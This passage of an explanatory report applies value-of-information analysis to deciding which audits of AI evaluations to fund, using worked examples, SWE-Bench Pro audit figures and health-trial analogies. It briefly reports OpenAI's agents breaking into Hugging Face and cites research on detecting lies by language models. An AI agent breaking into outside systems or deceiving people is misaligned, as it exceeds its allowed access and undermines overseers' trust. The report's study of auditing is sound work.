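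| Tasks checked | Cost | Average correction that would reverse the choice | EVSI | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5,000 | Above +46 points | Less than $50 | −$5,000 |
| 50 | $25,000 | Above +16 points | $22,000 | −$3,000 |
| 100 | $50,000 | Above +12 points | $60,500 | +$10,500 |
| 150 | $75,000 | Above +11 points | $88,000 | +$13,000 |
| 200 | $100,000 | Above +10 points | $107,000 | +$7,000 |

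The audit breaks even at about 60 tasks, and its net benefit peaks at about 135. Anything from 120 to 150 tasks comes within $500 of the peak, so the exact number hardly matters. Going from 150 to 200 tasks would add about $19,000 of value but cost $25,000, so the developer should stop before reaching 200.

These figures assume that the test contains far more tasks than the developer would check. (Its sampling error could still be 3 points if many of the tasks were variants of one another.) If the test had only 270 tasks, checking 150 would cover more than half of it and leave less to infer, so the EVSI would be about $137,000 instead of $88,000.

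### Why a small audit can be worth less than none

Checking 10 tasks costs $5,000 and is worth almost nothing, because the developer already has an opinion about how often the tests are wrong, and 10 tasks are too few to change it much. The developer would change its choice only if the check showed that the grader had wrongly failed the model on five of the ten tasks and wrongly passed it on none.

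With four tasks, no result could change the choice, according to the formula, even if the grader had been wrong about all four. (If that really happened, the developer should doubt its original estimate rather than trust the formula.)

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that the first small amount of information can be worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains why. When there are only a few options, each is the best choice over a range of beliefs. If the decision-maker's beliefs are well inside one of these ranges, information that moves them slightly doesn't change the choice.

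Whitmeyer also shows that this depends on the kind of information. Someone who can choose the most useful experiment of a given size gets some value from even a very small one. For the developer, that could be a short check that usually finds nothing but is decisive when it finds something. If a day spent reading the grader's logs had a 5% chance of revealing the exact size of the wrong-tests error, it would be worth 5% of the $202,000 EVPPI, or about $10,000, which is far more than the value of auditing 10 randomly chosen tasks.

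Spreading a budget thinly can therefore waste it. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* studies how to divide a fixed number of measurements among several options to find the best one. When there are many identical options, it is often better to ignore some and measure the rest properly. A developer with ten equally suspect tests might likewise do better to audit three well than to check five tasks in each of the ten.

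### Methods for more complicated audits

The shortcut works when there are two options, the loss is linear and the errors are normal. In more complicated cases, the analyst has to simulate the audit. The direct method is nested simulation, as for EVPPI, except that the outer loop draws a possible audit finding instead of a flaw's true size. Kunst and colleagues note that this could take weeks or months for a realistic health model, which is why analysts rarely calculated EVSI until faster methods appeared.

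For most audits, the simplest of these methods is regression, which *Fast efficient computation of expected value of sample information* (Strong, Brennan and Oakley, 2013) introduced for this purpose. It extends the curve-fitting method for EVPPI by also simulating the audit's result for each simulated set of errors. The analyst then fits a curve that uses this result, instead of the flaw itself, to predict net benefit.

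To simulate the findings of the 100-task audit, the computer would add a random number with a standard deviation of 3.5 points to each simulated wrong-tests error. The advantage of standard safeguards falls by about $0.57 million for each point of the simulated finding and reaches zero at about +12. Averaging the gains from findings above +12 gives $60,500, the same as the shortcut.

The analyst can compare many designs this way without rerunning the underlying model. For example, *Assessing the value for money, from a policy maker perspective* uses regression to compare 24 possible trials of an online programme for keeping weight off. It simulates 3,000 results for each trial and fits the regression with SAVI, a free online tool. Regression becomes difficult when a study measures more than five or six outcomes, because the curve needs too many inputs. An audit that reports one or two numbers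 is well within that limit.

The Gaussian approximation is useful for finding the best size for an audit. It expresses what the developer already believes as a number of observations, called the prior effective sample size. In the running example, an sd of 4 points is what the developer would have if it had already checked 35²/4², or about 77, tasks. Calling this number *n*₀ and the number of new checks *n*, the shortcut becomes:

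*s*′ = *s* × √(*n* / (*n* + *n*₀))

Once the analyst knows *n*₀, trying another audit size takes almost no extra work. The developer can also use *n*₀ to question its own figures, by asking whether its opinion of the graders deserves as much weight as 77 careful checks.

The approximation assumes that net benefit changes linearly with the unknown quantity. Li, Jalal and Heath (2023), in *Estimating the EVSI with Gaussian Approximations and Spline-Based Series Methods*, tested it on four simple problems. The approximation was accurate for the linear problem but greatly overestimated the EVSI for the three curved ones. Their correction for curvature matched the correct EVSI in all four. In a more realistic health model, the corrected version was less accurate than regression for studies with fewer than 30 patients. The correction or regression is therefore a better choice for a developer whose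 loss rises steeply above the threshold.

Moment matching suits audits that produce many different results at once. *Efficient Monte Carlo Estimation of the Expected Value of Sample Information* (2016) introduced it. The analyst simulates the audit only 30 to 50 times, calculates how much uncertainty about net benefit would remain each time, and averages the reductions to find how much uncertainty the audit would remove. The analyst then shrinks the spread of the EVPPI simulations to match that amount.

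In the examples in *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (2021), moment matching was 6 to 60 times faster than nested simulation. But the analyst has to rerun the decision model for each simulated audit, which may be slow. According to Kunst and colleagues, the method can also be inaccurate for studies with fewer than 10 observations, and works best when the EVPPI is more than 40% of the EVPI. In the running example, that share is about 52% for elicitation but only 15% for wrong tests.

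Kunst and colleagues also cover importance sampling, which gives more weight to the simulated errors that would make a particular finding likely. It can handle many outcomes, but the analyst must write down the exact probability of every possible finding, and the calculation can fail for large studies.

### When the auditors disagree: SWE-Bench Pro

All these methods need an estimate of the audit's own error. One way to get it is to have two groups audit the same tasks. OpenAI did this with SWE-Bench Pro, its recommended replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026).

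An automated filter first read the instructions, the hidden tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two groups then reviewed the flagged tasks:

- AI agents examined each task several times, with access to its code and the ability to run its tests. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark).
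- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken (34.1%).

OpenAI's overall estimate was that about 30% of the tasks were broken. It withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

At $500 a task, using the filter to review 286 tasks instead of 731 would save more than $220,000. But neither group examined the other 445 tasks in depth, so the audit does not show how many broken ones the filter missed. If 5% of those 445 were broken, the filter would have missed 22, or 3% of the benchmark.

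A random check of unflagged tasks would help. If reviewers checked 50 and found nothing wrong, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the unflagged tasks were broken.

The two groups may also have disagreed more than the totals suggest. They disagreed on 49 tasks if the engineers' list included every task on the agents' list, and on 123 if the lists overlapped as little as possible. OpenAI reports that the engineers agreed with the agents about the type of fault in 74% of cases, but doesn't report how many tasks were on both lists.

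The type of fault matters because overly strict tests lower a model's score and weak ones raise it. The engineers named weak tests as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents did so for 4.1%, which accounts for 5.3 points of the 6.7-point difference between the groups' totals. Correcting most of the net additional faults the engineers flagged would therefore lower a model's score.

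The value of adding the engineers therefore depends on the estimate after the agents' review. Evidence that lowers the estimate could make standard safeguards the better choice if the estimate is just above the threshold, but it won't change the decision if the estimate is already below the threshold and the developer plans to use standard safeguards. A developer could run the cheap agent review first and hire engineers only if the estimate is close enough to the threshold that their findings could change the decision.

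Neither total is the error in a model's score, because a model can pass a task that was counted as broken. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed only 144. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 56 of the tasks that the agents called broken, and at least 105 of those on the engineers' list.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

In the running example, the sd of 35 points per task includes the effect of some reviewer mistakes. If the grader wrongly failed the model on 4% of tasks and wrongly passed it on 1%, and the reviewers were always right, the sd would be only 22 points. Checking 100 tasks would then be worth about $120,000 instead of $60,500. Perfect reviewing would therefore be worth about $600 more per task to the developer.

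Mistakes that all the reviewers share are more damaging, because checking more tasks does not average them out. The reviewers might all be too strict about what a task description needs to include. If this adds an error with a standard deviation of 3 points to the correction, however many tasks they check, the EVSI of checking 150 tasks falls from $88,000 to about $40,000. Even an unlimited number of checks would be worth only $81,000, and at $500 per check, no audit of any size would pay for itself within the year. The developer would do better to have a second group with different habits review some of the tasks, as OpenAI did.

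The way reviewers select tasks can also reduce the value of an audit. Observational studies in medicine have much the same problem, because patients who choose a treatment may differ from those who don't. In *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies*, Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026) simulated randomised trials and then removed patients so that the treated and untreated groups differed in age. Giving more weight to underrepresented patients removed the bias on average, but the results were less precise, so the EVSI was still lower than for a randomised trial.

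In a simple example, it took about 180 patients to match the value of 100 in a randomised trial. In a model of chemotherapy, it took about 2,250 to match 1,000, while a standard formula for adjusting the sample size gave only 1,792. A developer who checks failed tasks more often than passed ones can use the same kind of weighting, but will need a larger sample. Weighting cannot help if the developer checks no passed tasks.

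Reviewers may also be unable to reach a verdict on some tasks, perhaps because the software no longer runs. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (2026) gives a method for calculating how much larger a study must be to make up for missing results.

### Counting later decisions

One study can improve many decisions. In health technology assessment, the EVSI is usually calculated per patient. To get the ENBS, analysts multiply it by the number of patients whose treatment the study could affect, then subtract the study's cost (Heath, Hunink and colleagues, 2021, *Prioritisation and design of clinical trials*).

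A Canadian trial studied breech babies, who are positioned to be born feet or bottom first. Doctors can try to turn the baby by pressing on the mother's abdomen, and the trial compared doing this earlier or later in pregnancy. Andrew Willan and Matthew Kowgier later calculated how large the trial should have been to produce as much value as possible. They assumed that avoiding a caesarean was worth $1,000 and that the result would affect 100,000 births a year for 20 years.

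| | Conventional design | Design with the highest ENBS |
|---|---|---|
| Women in each group | 730 | 345 |
| Cost | $2,836,000 | $1,604,000 |
| ENBS | $179,000 | $736,383 |

The conventional design needed enough women to have an 80% probability of detecting an 8-point difference in the caesarean rate. The value-based design stops adding women when another participant would cost more than her data are worth. The information from the smaller trial is worth only about a dollar per birth, but over the 2 million births that is enough to cover the trial's cost.

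In an evaluation audit, the later model releases that rely on the same test correspond to the patients. OpenAI reports benchmark results with each release, so repairing a grader could improve several decisions.

Each model will have a different margin, though, so a developer shouldn't just multiply the EVSI by the number of releases. The 100-task audit would be worth about $350 a year with a margin of 10 points, but $1.2 million with no margin. One later model close to the threshold could therefore account for nearly all of the audit's value.

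Suppose the developer expects one more release, with a margin of 3 points, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it will still be using the test then. The 150-task audit would be worth about $314,000 for that release if the test were still in use, so its expected value is about $157,000. Adding the $88,000 for the current release and subtracting the $75,000 cost gives an ENBS of about $170,000, compared with $13,000 for the current release alone. The best choice would then be a larger audit of around 240 tasks.

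Some findings carry over to later models better than others. A grader repair still applies, although the team has to recalculate the average correction because a stronger model will reach different tasks. Findings about elicitation may go out of date sooner, because a new model may work best with different tools.

The developer also has to estimate how long the test will remain useful, and 20 years would be far too long. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified after 18 months and withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months later. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to July 8.

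Scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about 7 points a month. If scores on the cyberattack test rose that quickly, the developer's 5-point margin would disappear in less than a month. After one or two releases, every new model might be clearly above the threshold, and further audits of the test would then be worth little.

### Tests that cannot observe the relevant quantity

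A study has an EVSI of zero if it doesn't measure anything the decision depends on, even if it is large, careful and cheap. PilotGate, the framework in Srivastava's November 2026 paper on choosing trial deployments of business AI, applies this rule explicitly. It calculates a pilot's EVSI with the normal shortcut, using the number of cases and how much the results vary from case to case, and counts the benefits over three years.

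One of Srivastava's invented cases is an AI system that would issue refunds without human approval. Srivastava rejects a live pilot costing $200,000 because its expected value of sample information (EVSI) is $86,105, and even perfect information would be worth only $88,629. The alternative is a $15,000 "shadow run", in which the system decides what it would do but no refund goes out. This would show how often the system makes mistakes but not how much money it saves, so Srivastava gives it an EVSI of zero for deciding whether the system is worth having.

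Srivastava still recommends the shadow run, because the error rate could help decide whether to allow a limited live pilot later. The paper doesn't put a value on the pilot decision, so it's unclear whether the run is worth $15,000. An audit can be worthless for one decision and useful for another, so the developer needs to calculate its value separately for each.

A second case shows that a high EVSI is not enough either. A version of the refund system that needs human approval has the highest EVSI of all, at $335,104 for a pilot costing $140,000. But that figure assumes the company is free to act on what it learns. Under the framework's rules, the system would be too risky to expand at the proposed scale even if every safeguard worked. No pilot result could lead to that expansion, so the information is worth nothing for the company's actual decision. Srivastava recommends redesigning the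 system before considering a pilot.

The EVSI of every live pilot in the paper is at least 96% of its EVPI, compared with 61% for the elicitation effort and 43% for checking 150 tasks. The pilots' percentages are so high partly because the calculation counts only random variation between cases. It leaves out bias, such as staff handling refunds more carefully when they know they are being measured. A developer who left out its auditors' shared mistakes would overvalue its audits in the same way.

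## Choosing among audits under a budget and a deadline

The developer in the running example now has values for two audits. The elicitation effort is worth about $415,000 a year, and checking 150 tasks for grading errors is worth about $88,000. To decide whether to run one, both or neither, the developer needs to know the full cost of each and how much the two would be worth together.

### What an audit costs

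An audit mainly requires expert time, compute, access and calendar time. Suppose the elicitation effort takes two weeks and costs $150,000: $60,000 for engineers, $80,000 for compute and $10,000 for setting up secure access. Checking 150 tasks costs $75,000, nearly all of it for experts. The engineers' availability may be a tighter limit than money. If both audits need the same five engineers, only one can finish before the release review, whatever the budget.

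Access is the hardest of these to budget for. An outside auditor may need to see things a company regards as trade secrets, and *Frontier AI Auditing* includes deep access to non-public information in its definition of an audit. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, asked whether other resources could make up for a lack of access. They trained small neural networks to carry out three kinds of audit, varying each network's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see.

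The answer depended on the audit:

- For measuring whether a model treats two groups differently, more queries and a larger network helped more than deeper access.
- For detecting whether a company had swapped in a false answer to a query, access to the model's internal layers was decisive.
- For detecting lies by language models, seeing one internal layer helped a great deal, and seeing more added little. When the lies were of a kind the network had not met in training, more access sometimes made it worse.

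The first two experiments used small models built for the purpose, and none of the three tested dangerous capabilities. But the method could help a developer and an auditor negotiate. If the developer refuses to show the model's internals, the auditor can work out whether extra queries would be an adequate substitute and what they would cost.

Auditors are often short of time too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. The investigators had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

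Delay can cost far more than the investigation itself. Homer, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, valued a possible trial of a bladder test that surgeons sometimes do before operating. They estimated that the information would be worth £30 million to the health service. The trial would cost £1.8 million to run, and patients would lose another £8.9 million of benefit while the health service waited for the result. An analyst who counted only the budget would therefore have missed five sixths of the total cost. The trial was still worth about £19 million after subtracting both costs.

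### Why ranking audits one at a time can fail

The value of one audit depends on which others the developer runs. A developer who values each audit separately and funds them in order of value until the budget runs out can therefore choose a poor set.

Some audits are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Learning the exact size of the elicitation error is worth about $680,000 and learning the size of the wrong-tests error is worth about $202,000, for a total of about $880,000. Learning both is worth about $1.04 million. The extra $160,000 comes mostly from cases where the two errors together would use up the 5-point margin but neither would alone.

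In an extreme case, two audits can each be worth nothing alone but be valuable as a pair, so a developer who assesses flaws one at a time would drop both. Suppose a developer with the same 5-point margin suspects two bugs. Each has a 50% chance of having hidden 6 points of capability and a 50% chance of having hidden none, so the developer has already added 3 points for each. Confirming one bug would raise the estimate by only 3 more points, too little to change the decision. Confirming both would raise it by 6, one point past the threshold. The chance that both bugs are confirmed is 25%, so learning about both is worth $250,000 a year.

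Other audits overlap. Suppose the developer could hire a second elicitation team as good as the first, at the same price. Either team alone would be worth $415,000, but both would estimate the same error, so the second would mostly confirm what the first found.

| Set of audits | Cost | Value per year | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 150 tasks | $75,000 | $88,000 | $13,000 |
| One elicitation team | $150,000 | $415,000 | $265,000 |
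| Two elicitation teams | $300,000 | $524,000 | $224,000 |
| One elicitation team and 150 tasks | $225,000 | $668,000 | $443,000 |
| Two elicitation teams and 150 tasks | $375,000 | $774,000 | $399,000 |

With a budget of $300,000, a developer working down the list would hire both teams and have nothing left for the graders. Hiring one team and checking the tasks would be worth nearly twice as much after costs, and would leave $75,000 unspent. The task check looked barely worthwhile by itself, but adding it to one elicitation team raises the total value by about $254,000. (These figures assume that the two teams make independent mistakes. If they would miss the same tricks, the second team is worth even less.)

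Priority lists in many other fields have the same problem. Cox (2009) argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* that when the benefits of different risk-reducing measures are uncertain and correlated, funding them in ranked order doesn't achieve the largest reduction in risk for the money. Cox recommends choosing the whole set of measures together, as an investor chooses a portfolio, and finds that scoring systems for terrorism, computer vulnerabilities and business risks generally don't do this.

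For a small number of audits, the developer can simply try every set. Ten possible audits make 1,024 sets, counting the one with no audits in it. If the errors are independent and normal, valuing a set takes one line of a spreadsheet:

1. For each flaw, calculate how far the audits of that flaw would be likely to move the best estimate. This is *s*′ in the earlier formula, and it is 5.0 points for one elicitation team and 3.3 for the task check.
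2. Square these figures, add them up and take the square root. For this pair, the result is 6.0 points.
3. Put the result into the same formula as before, which gives $668,000.

When there are too many sets of audits to compare, the developer can start with the best single audit and keep adding whichever one increases the total net value most. This would find the best set in the table, but it would miss the pair of bugs, because auditing either one alone appears to add no value. The developer should therefore also try adding audits two at a time.

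### Screening, ordering and stopping

The developer can run one audit, look at the result and then decide whether to run another, rather than commit to a whole set in advance.

Very cheap screens should usually come first. At the $0.60 per task reported for automated auditing, an AI system could read 1,000 tasks for about $600, little more than the price of one expert check in the example. The results could show experts which tasks are most likely to be broken, or reveal a fault so large that the developer has to rebuild the test before doing anything else.

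A screen that finds no flaws is weaker evidence. The system in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* fully identified 15 of the 24 flaws that reviewers had already found in a set of bioinformatics tasks. Half of its 28 findings matched a known flaw, though some of the others may have been real flaws that the reviewers missed. On a second benchmark, it identified 10 of 12 flaws that the benchmark's creators had confirmed. A higher rate was to be expected there, because another AI audit, described in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had discovered those 12 flaws, so they were all of a kind that AI systems can find.

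Experts who check a screen's findings may also defer to them. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for failures in a shopping assistant, with and without AI help. When the AI helper flagged a failure, participants recorded the same type of failure 96% of the time. They submitted 150 of its 160 draft reports unchanged. The AI may often have been right, but one participant admitted to spending little time thinking about the reports when the AI was helping. A developer paying $500 for an expert's opinion should probably ask for it before showing the expert the screen's findings.

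After the screens, the order of the expensive audits matters. Griffin (2010), in *Dealing with uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies*, worked with Nicky Welton and Karl Claxton to calculate the value of research done in stages. In their calculation, a second study goes ahead only if it is still worth more than it costs, given what the first one found.

Their example is a treatment with long-term side effects. A trial to measure how often the side effects occur would be long and expensive. If a small study first found that they hardly affect patients' quality of life, their frequency couldn't change the decision and the trial would be unnecessary. The small study might not have looked like a priority on its own, because much of its value comes from sometimes avoiding the large one.

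The developer in the running example could start with the elicitation effort and recalculate the value of the task check afterwards:

| Elicitation finding | New best estimate | Value of checking 150 tasks | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 40.8 | About $2,000 | Stop |
| +2 (as expected) | 45.0 | $88,000 | Check the tasks |
| +8 | 49.2 | About $920,000 | Check the tasks |

The check is worth its $75,000 cost if the new estimate is within about 5 points of the threshold. This happens about half the time, and the developer can skip the check otherwise. Running the audits in this order is worth about $474,000 after costs, compared with $443,000 for running both regardless of the new estimate.

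Starting with the cheaper audit is slightly worse here. If the developer checked the tasks first, it would still go on to the elicitation effort 77% of the time, and the sequence would be worth about $461,000. So "cheapest first" is a good rule for a screen that costs almost nothing, but for larger audits the developer also has to consider which audit's result is more likely to make the other unnecessary.

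Staging the audits takes longer, because the second can't begin until the first is finished. If the release review is two weeks away and there is no time for a second round, the developer should run both audits at once. Griffin also advises this when the second study would be worthwhile whatever the first found.

The developer should redo the calculation after every finding, for all the remaining audits, not just the next one planned. It should stop auditing when no remaining audit, or combination of audits, is worth more than its cost.

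### Deploying during the audit or waiting for it

Health systems often have to decide about a new treatment while the evidence is still poor. They could approve it and keep studying it, but approval can make the research harder. *Informing a decision framework* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2012), a report on when NICE should ask for more evidence, attributes this partly to manufacturers having little incentive to pay for a trial once they can sell the drug. Doctors may also think it unethical to give some patients an older treatment when an approved one is available.

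The report therefore considers four recommendations NICE can make: approve a treatment, reject it, approve it while research continues ("approval with research"), or allow it only for patients taking part in a study ("only in research"). Seven questions help NICE choose among them, and each has an equivalent for an AI release.

| Question about a treatment | Question about an AI release | Answer in the running example |
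|---|---|---|
| Is it expected to be cost-effective? | Are standard safeguards the best option on today's evidence? | Yes, by $5 million a year |
| Are there significant costs that nobody can recover? | Would release commit the developer to something it can't undo? | Not if the model stays on the developer's own servers |
| Does more research seem worthwhile? | Could an audit be worth more than it costs? | Yes |
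| Is the research possible with approval? | Can the audit continue after release? | Yes |
| Will other uncertainties resolve over time? | Will something else soon settle the question, or make it irrelevant? | Assumed not |
| Are the benefits of research greater than the costs? | Is the audit still worthwhile after allowing for the time it takes? | Yes |
| Are the benefits of approval greater than the costs? | Is releasing now worth more than what it would put at risk? | Depends on whether the developer can reverse the release |

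Claxton and colleagues show that "only in research" can be a better choice than "approval with research" even for a treatment that looks cost-effective. This can happen if approval would prevent valuable research or commit money that the health system couldn't get back.

Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, point out that some evidence, such as the frequency of rare side effects, may only be available once a treatment is in wide use. It can then make sense to approve a treatment that does not look cost-effective, if the information gained is worth more than the expected losses. A developer might likewise learn things from a limited release that no test could reveal, such as what attackers try to do with the model.

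In the running example, the developer can release the model with standard safeguards and run the elicitation effort meanwhile, or wait for the result. Waiting here means using the stronger safeguards for two weeks. The calculation compares each choice with releasing the model and not auditing it:

- If the developer releases the model now, the audit's finding can improve only the remaining 351 days of the year. It is therefore worth $415,000 × 351/365, or about $399,000. Subtracting the $150,000 cost leaves about $249,000.
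- If the developer waits, it also loses two weeks of the $5 million a year by which standard safeguards are expected to be better. That is about $192,000, which leaves about $57,000.

Releasing the model during the audit is better than waiting by $192,000, and waiting is still better than not auditing. Waiting would stop being worthwhile if the audit took longer than about 18 days, or if the developer withheld the model entirely and that cost more than $249,000 every two weeks.

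This assumes that the developer can tighten the safeguards as soon as it gets a bad result. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), people will keep copies that it can't take back. An audit after release then can't change the decision to release, though it may help with later decisions.

| Health recommendation | AI equivalent | Net value if the release is reversible | Net value if it is not |
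|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Release, no audit | 0 | 0 |
| Approval with research | Release, audit meanwhile | $249,000 | −$150,000 |
| Only in research | Wait for the audit, then choose | $57,000 | $57,000 |
| Reject | Use stronger safeguards all year, no audit | −$5 million | −$5 million |

So the developer should audit during deployment if it can reverse the release, and before deployment if it can't.

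Many releases are somewhere in between. Customers may build products on the model, then complain or leave when new safeguards break those products. If tightening the safeguards after release cost the developer $1 million, the developer would do it only after a fairly bad finding, and auditing after release would be worth about $114,000 instead of $249,000. If tightening them cost more than about $1.55 million, it would be better to wait.

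The developer may also be less willing to act once the model is on sale. Claxton and colleagues describe a similar problem at NICE, which can't credibly threaten to withdraw a treatment if the manufacturer fails to do the promised research. If the AI developer were certain to act on a bad result before release but had only a 50% chance of acting on one afterward, the audit would be worth about $57,000 before release and $49,000 after. A company that wants to deploy before auditing could strengthen its case by publishing in advance what audit result would make it tighten the safeguards.

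The linear loss also favours early release, because it treats two weeks of exposure as a small part of a year's expected harm. If a serious attack could happen in the first few days, or attackers could use that time to extract something of lasting value, those two weeks could account for most of the harm, and the developer should wait.

### Barrett and colleagues' scoring rule

Full calculations take time, and a team with 40 suspected flaws may want something quicker. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, propose a score for deciding which doubts about a safety case to investigate first. They developed it for the argument that a model is unable to help with cyberattacks. For each doubt, the team estimates three numbers between 0 and 1:

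- probability: how likely the doubt is to prove justified;
- impact: how much confidence in the safety case's main claim would rise if the doubt proved unfounded;
- effort: how much work it would take to find out.

With a weight *w* for each, the score is:

score = (*w*₁ × probability + *w*₂ × impact) ÷ (*w*₃ × effort)

The score applies only after two earlier steps. The first step covers doubts about the argument's logic, since the other doubts don't matter if the reasoning is wrong. The second covers doubts that would require large changes to the system or the argument, because those changes could make work on smaller doubts useless.

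The score is illustrated with two doubts about a plan to take a model offline within a week of a new kind of attack. One is that new kinds of cyberattack have sometimes gone unnoticed for many weeks. The other is that managers under pressure have failed to follow shutdown procedures. All the numbers in the example are hypothetical.

| Doubt | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score with all weights at 1 |
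|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks go unnoticed | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Managers don't shut the model down | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The team would therefore look into unnoticed attacks first.

Barrett and colleagues have sensible reasons for each part of the rule. Starting with the most likely doubts shortens the expected time to finding a real problem, which matters if a dangerous model is already in use. Starting with easy ones lets the team settle more doubts with the same resources, and may turn up a "show-stopper" sooner. If every doubt will eventually need an answer, and one justified doubt is enough to stop a deployment, ranking doubts by probability divided by effort is the best way to find the first justified one quickly.

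A developer that can afford to investigate only a few flaws has a different problem, and adding probability to impact then works badly. Consider two invented flaws:

| Flaw | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score | Probability × impact ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain but irrelevant | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1.90 | 0.002 |
| Uncertain but decisive | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.24 |

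The score puts the irrelevant flaw first, so the team would spend its time confirming something that it already believes and that hardly matters. The first two steps would prevent this only if the decisive flaw happened to involve the argument's logic or require large changes.

For this pair, any weight on impact above about 1.8 puts the decisive flaw first. But a flaw with no impact still gets a positive score from its probability, and that score becomes very large if the flaw is easy to check. If the near-certain flaw took an effort of only 0.1 to check, the weight on impact would have to be about 15 to put the decisive flaw first. Multiplying probability by impact avoids this, because a flaw with no impact then scores zero.

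Multiplying these particular numbers is still only a rough fix, because the probability is the chance that the doubt is justified, while the impact is what happens if it is *not* justified. Neither number measures how close the decision is, and a flaw could greatly reduce confidence in a safety case without changing what the developer would do.

The paper acknowledges several of these limits. In its own example, impact was about a tenth of probability, so the choice of weights could largely determine the ranking, and the paper recommends testing different weights. It also notes that the rule assumes the doubts are independent. In practice, one investigation may provide evidence about several doubts, and if one doubt proves justified, the resulting changes may make another irrelevant.

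Multiplying likelihood by impact can mislead when the inputs are only labels such as "low" and "high". *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that ranking threats by such categories can reverse their true order, and do worse than choosing at random, when the least likely threats have the largest impact. Suspected flaws may well follow this pattern, since small grading errors are common and a test whose answers have all leaked is rare.

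A better quick rule uses three guesses that a team can make in a meeting:

rough value = chance that the audit would reverse the decision × average gain if it did − cost

For the elicitation effort, multiplying a chance of about 16% by an average gain of about $2.6 million a year gives $415,000 before subtracting the cost, the same as the full calculation. In practice the guesses will be less accurate, but a flaw that couldn't affect the decision will still score below zero. The team still has to look for audits that overlap or are worth more together.

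### How practitioners set priorities

Little published evidence shows how people who work with AI audits choose what to look at first. In the second part of their study, Park and colleagues showed four responsible-AI practitioners the findings about the shopping assistant and asked them to think aloud as they used a dashboard that summarised the failures.

All four started with how many attacks had succeeded, where and how badly, but then went in different directions:

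- One opened the category with the most failures, and asked whether the model was at fault or a content filter was missing.
- One looked first at privacy, fairness and breaches of policy, because that team would escalate such problems however rare they were.
- One put severity ahead of frequency.
- One began with safety failures and with tests for unequal treatment of different groups, and wanted to know who had done the testing and what "safety" covered.

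The second practitioner's approach is closest to value-of-information analysis because it starts from the problems that would make the organisation act. Counting failures is furthest from it, since a team may learn nothing new from a hundred failures with the same known cause but could change a release over a single unexplained failure.

Four people are too few to show what is typical, and they were sorting failures that auditors had already found in a shopping assistant, rather than suspected flaws in a test of dangerous capabilities. But their differences suggest that an evaluation team should agree on its priorities before it sees the list of flaws. Otherwise, its choice of audits may depend on who happens to read the list first.

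## How health technology assessment has used the method

Health bodies have been trying the method on medical research for more than twenty years, while AI developers have hardly any experience of choosing audits by their value. Health analysts can now carry out the whole calculation, and a simplified version takes less than a week. Persuading research funders to act on the results has been much harder.

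### The PRECIOUS stroke trial

Older people often develop an infection or fever in the first days after a stroke, and those who do are more likely to die or recover poorly. The PRECIOUS trial tested three drugs that might prevent these complications: metoclopramide, which reduces vomiting; ceftriaxone, an antibiotic; and paracetamol. The trial had 1,493 patients in eight groups, one for each possible combination of the drugs, including none.

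Vervaart, de Jonge and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections*, used the results to assess which option the Dutch health system should choose and whether another trial would be worthwhile. They used patients' disability 90 days after the stroke to project 20 years of costs and QALYs. With a QALY valued at €50,000, giving all three drugs had the highest expected net benefit, about €11,700 per patient more than standard care, but it was the best of the eight options in only 34% of the simulations.

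| What the health system learns | Value per patient |
|---|---|
| Everything (EVPI) | €8,959 |
| Disability outcomes with all three drugs (EVPPI) | €3,353 |
| Disability outcomes with metoclopramide and ceftriaxone (EVPPI) | €2,537 |
| Disability outcomes with ceftriaxone alone (EVPPI) | €2,004 |
| Results of a new 160-patient trial (EVSI) | €1,697 |
| Results of a new 4,000-patient trial (EVSI) | €7,549 |

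Better estimates of care costs, quality of life or the risk of another stroke would hardly affect the decision. More evidence on paracetamol alone would also make little difference, because that treatment was unlikely to be the best option whatever a trial found.

The 4,000-patient trial has by far the higher EVSI, but it could easily be the wrong one to run. Vervaart and colleagues assumed that a trial would recruit 80 patients a month and need another nine months for follow-up and analysis, so this one would take 59 months. About 1,291 Dutch patients a month face the decision. If the results would be useful only for the next five years, they could help only one month's patients. That benefit would be worth about €10 million, and the trial would cost €6.6 million.

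The best trial for a five-year period would have 1,202 patients and an ENBS of €227 million. If the results stayed useful for 20 years, the best size would be 2,461 patients and the ENBS €1.3 billion. A trial of only the three options with the highest EVPPI would be worth about as much and need roughly half to two thirds as many patients.

### Immunoglobulin for severe sepsis

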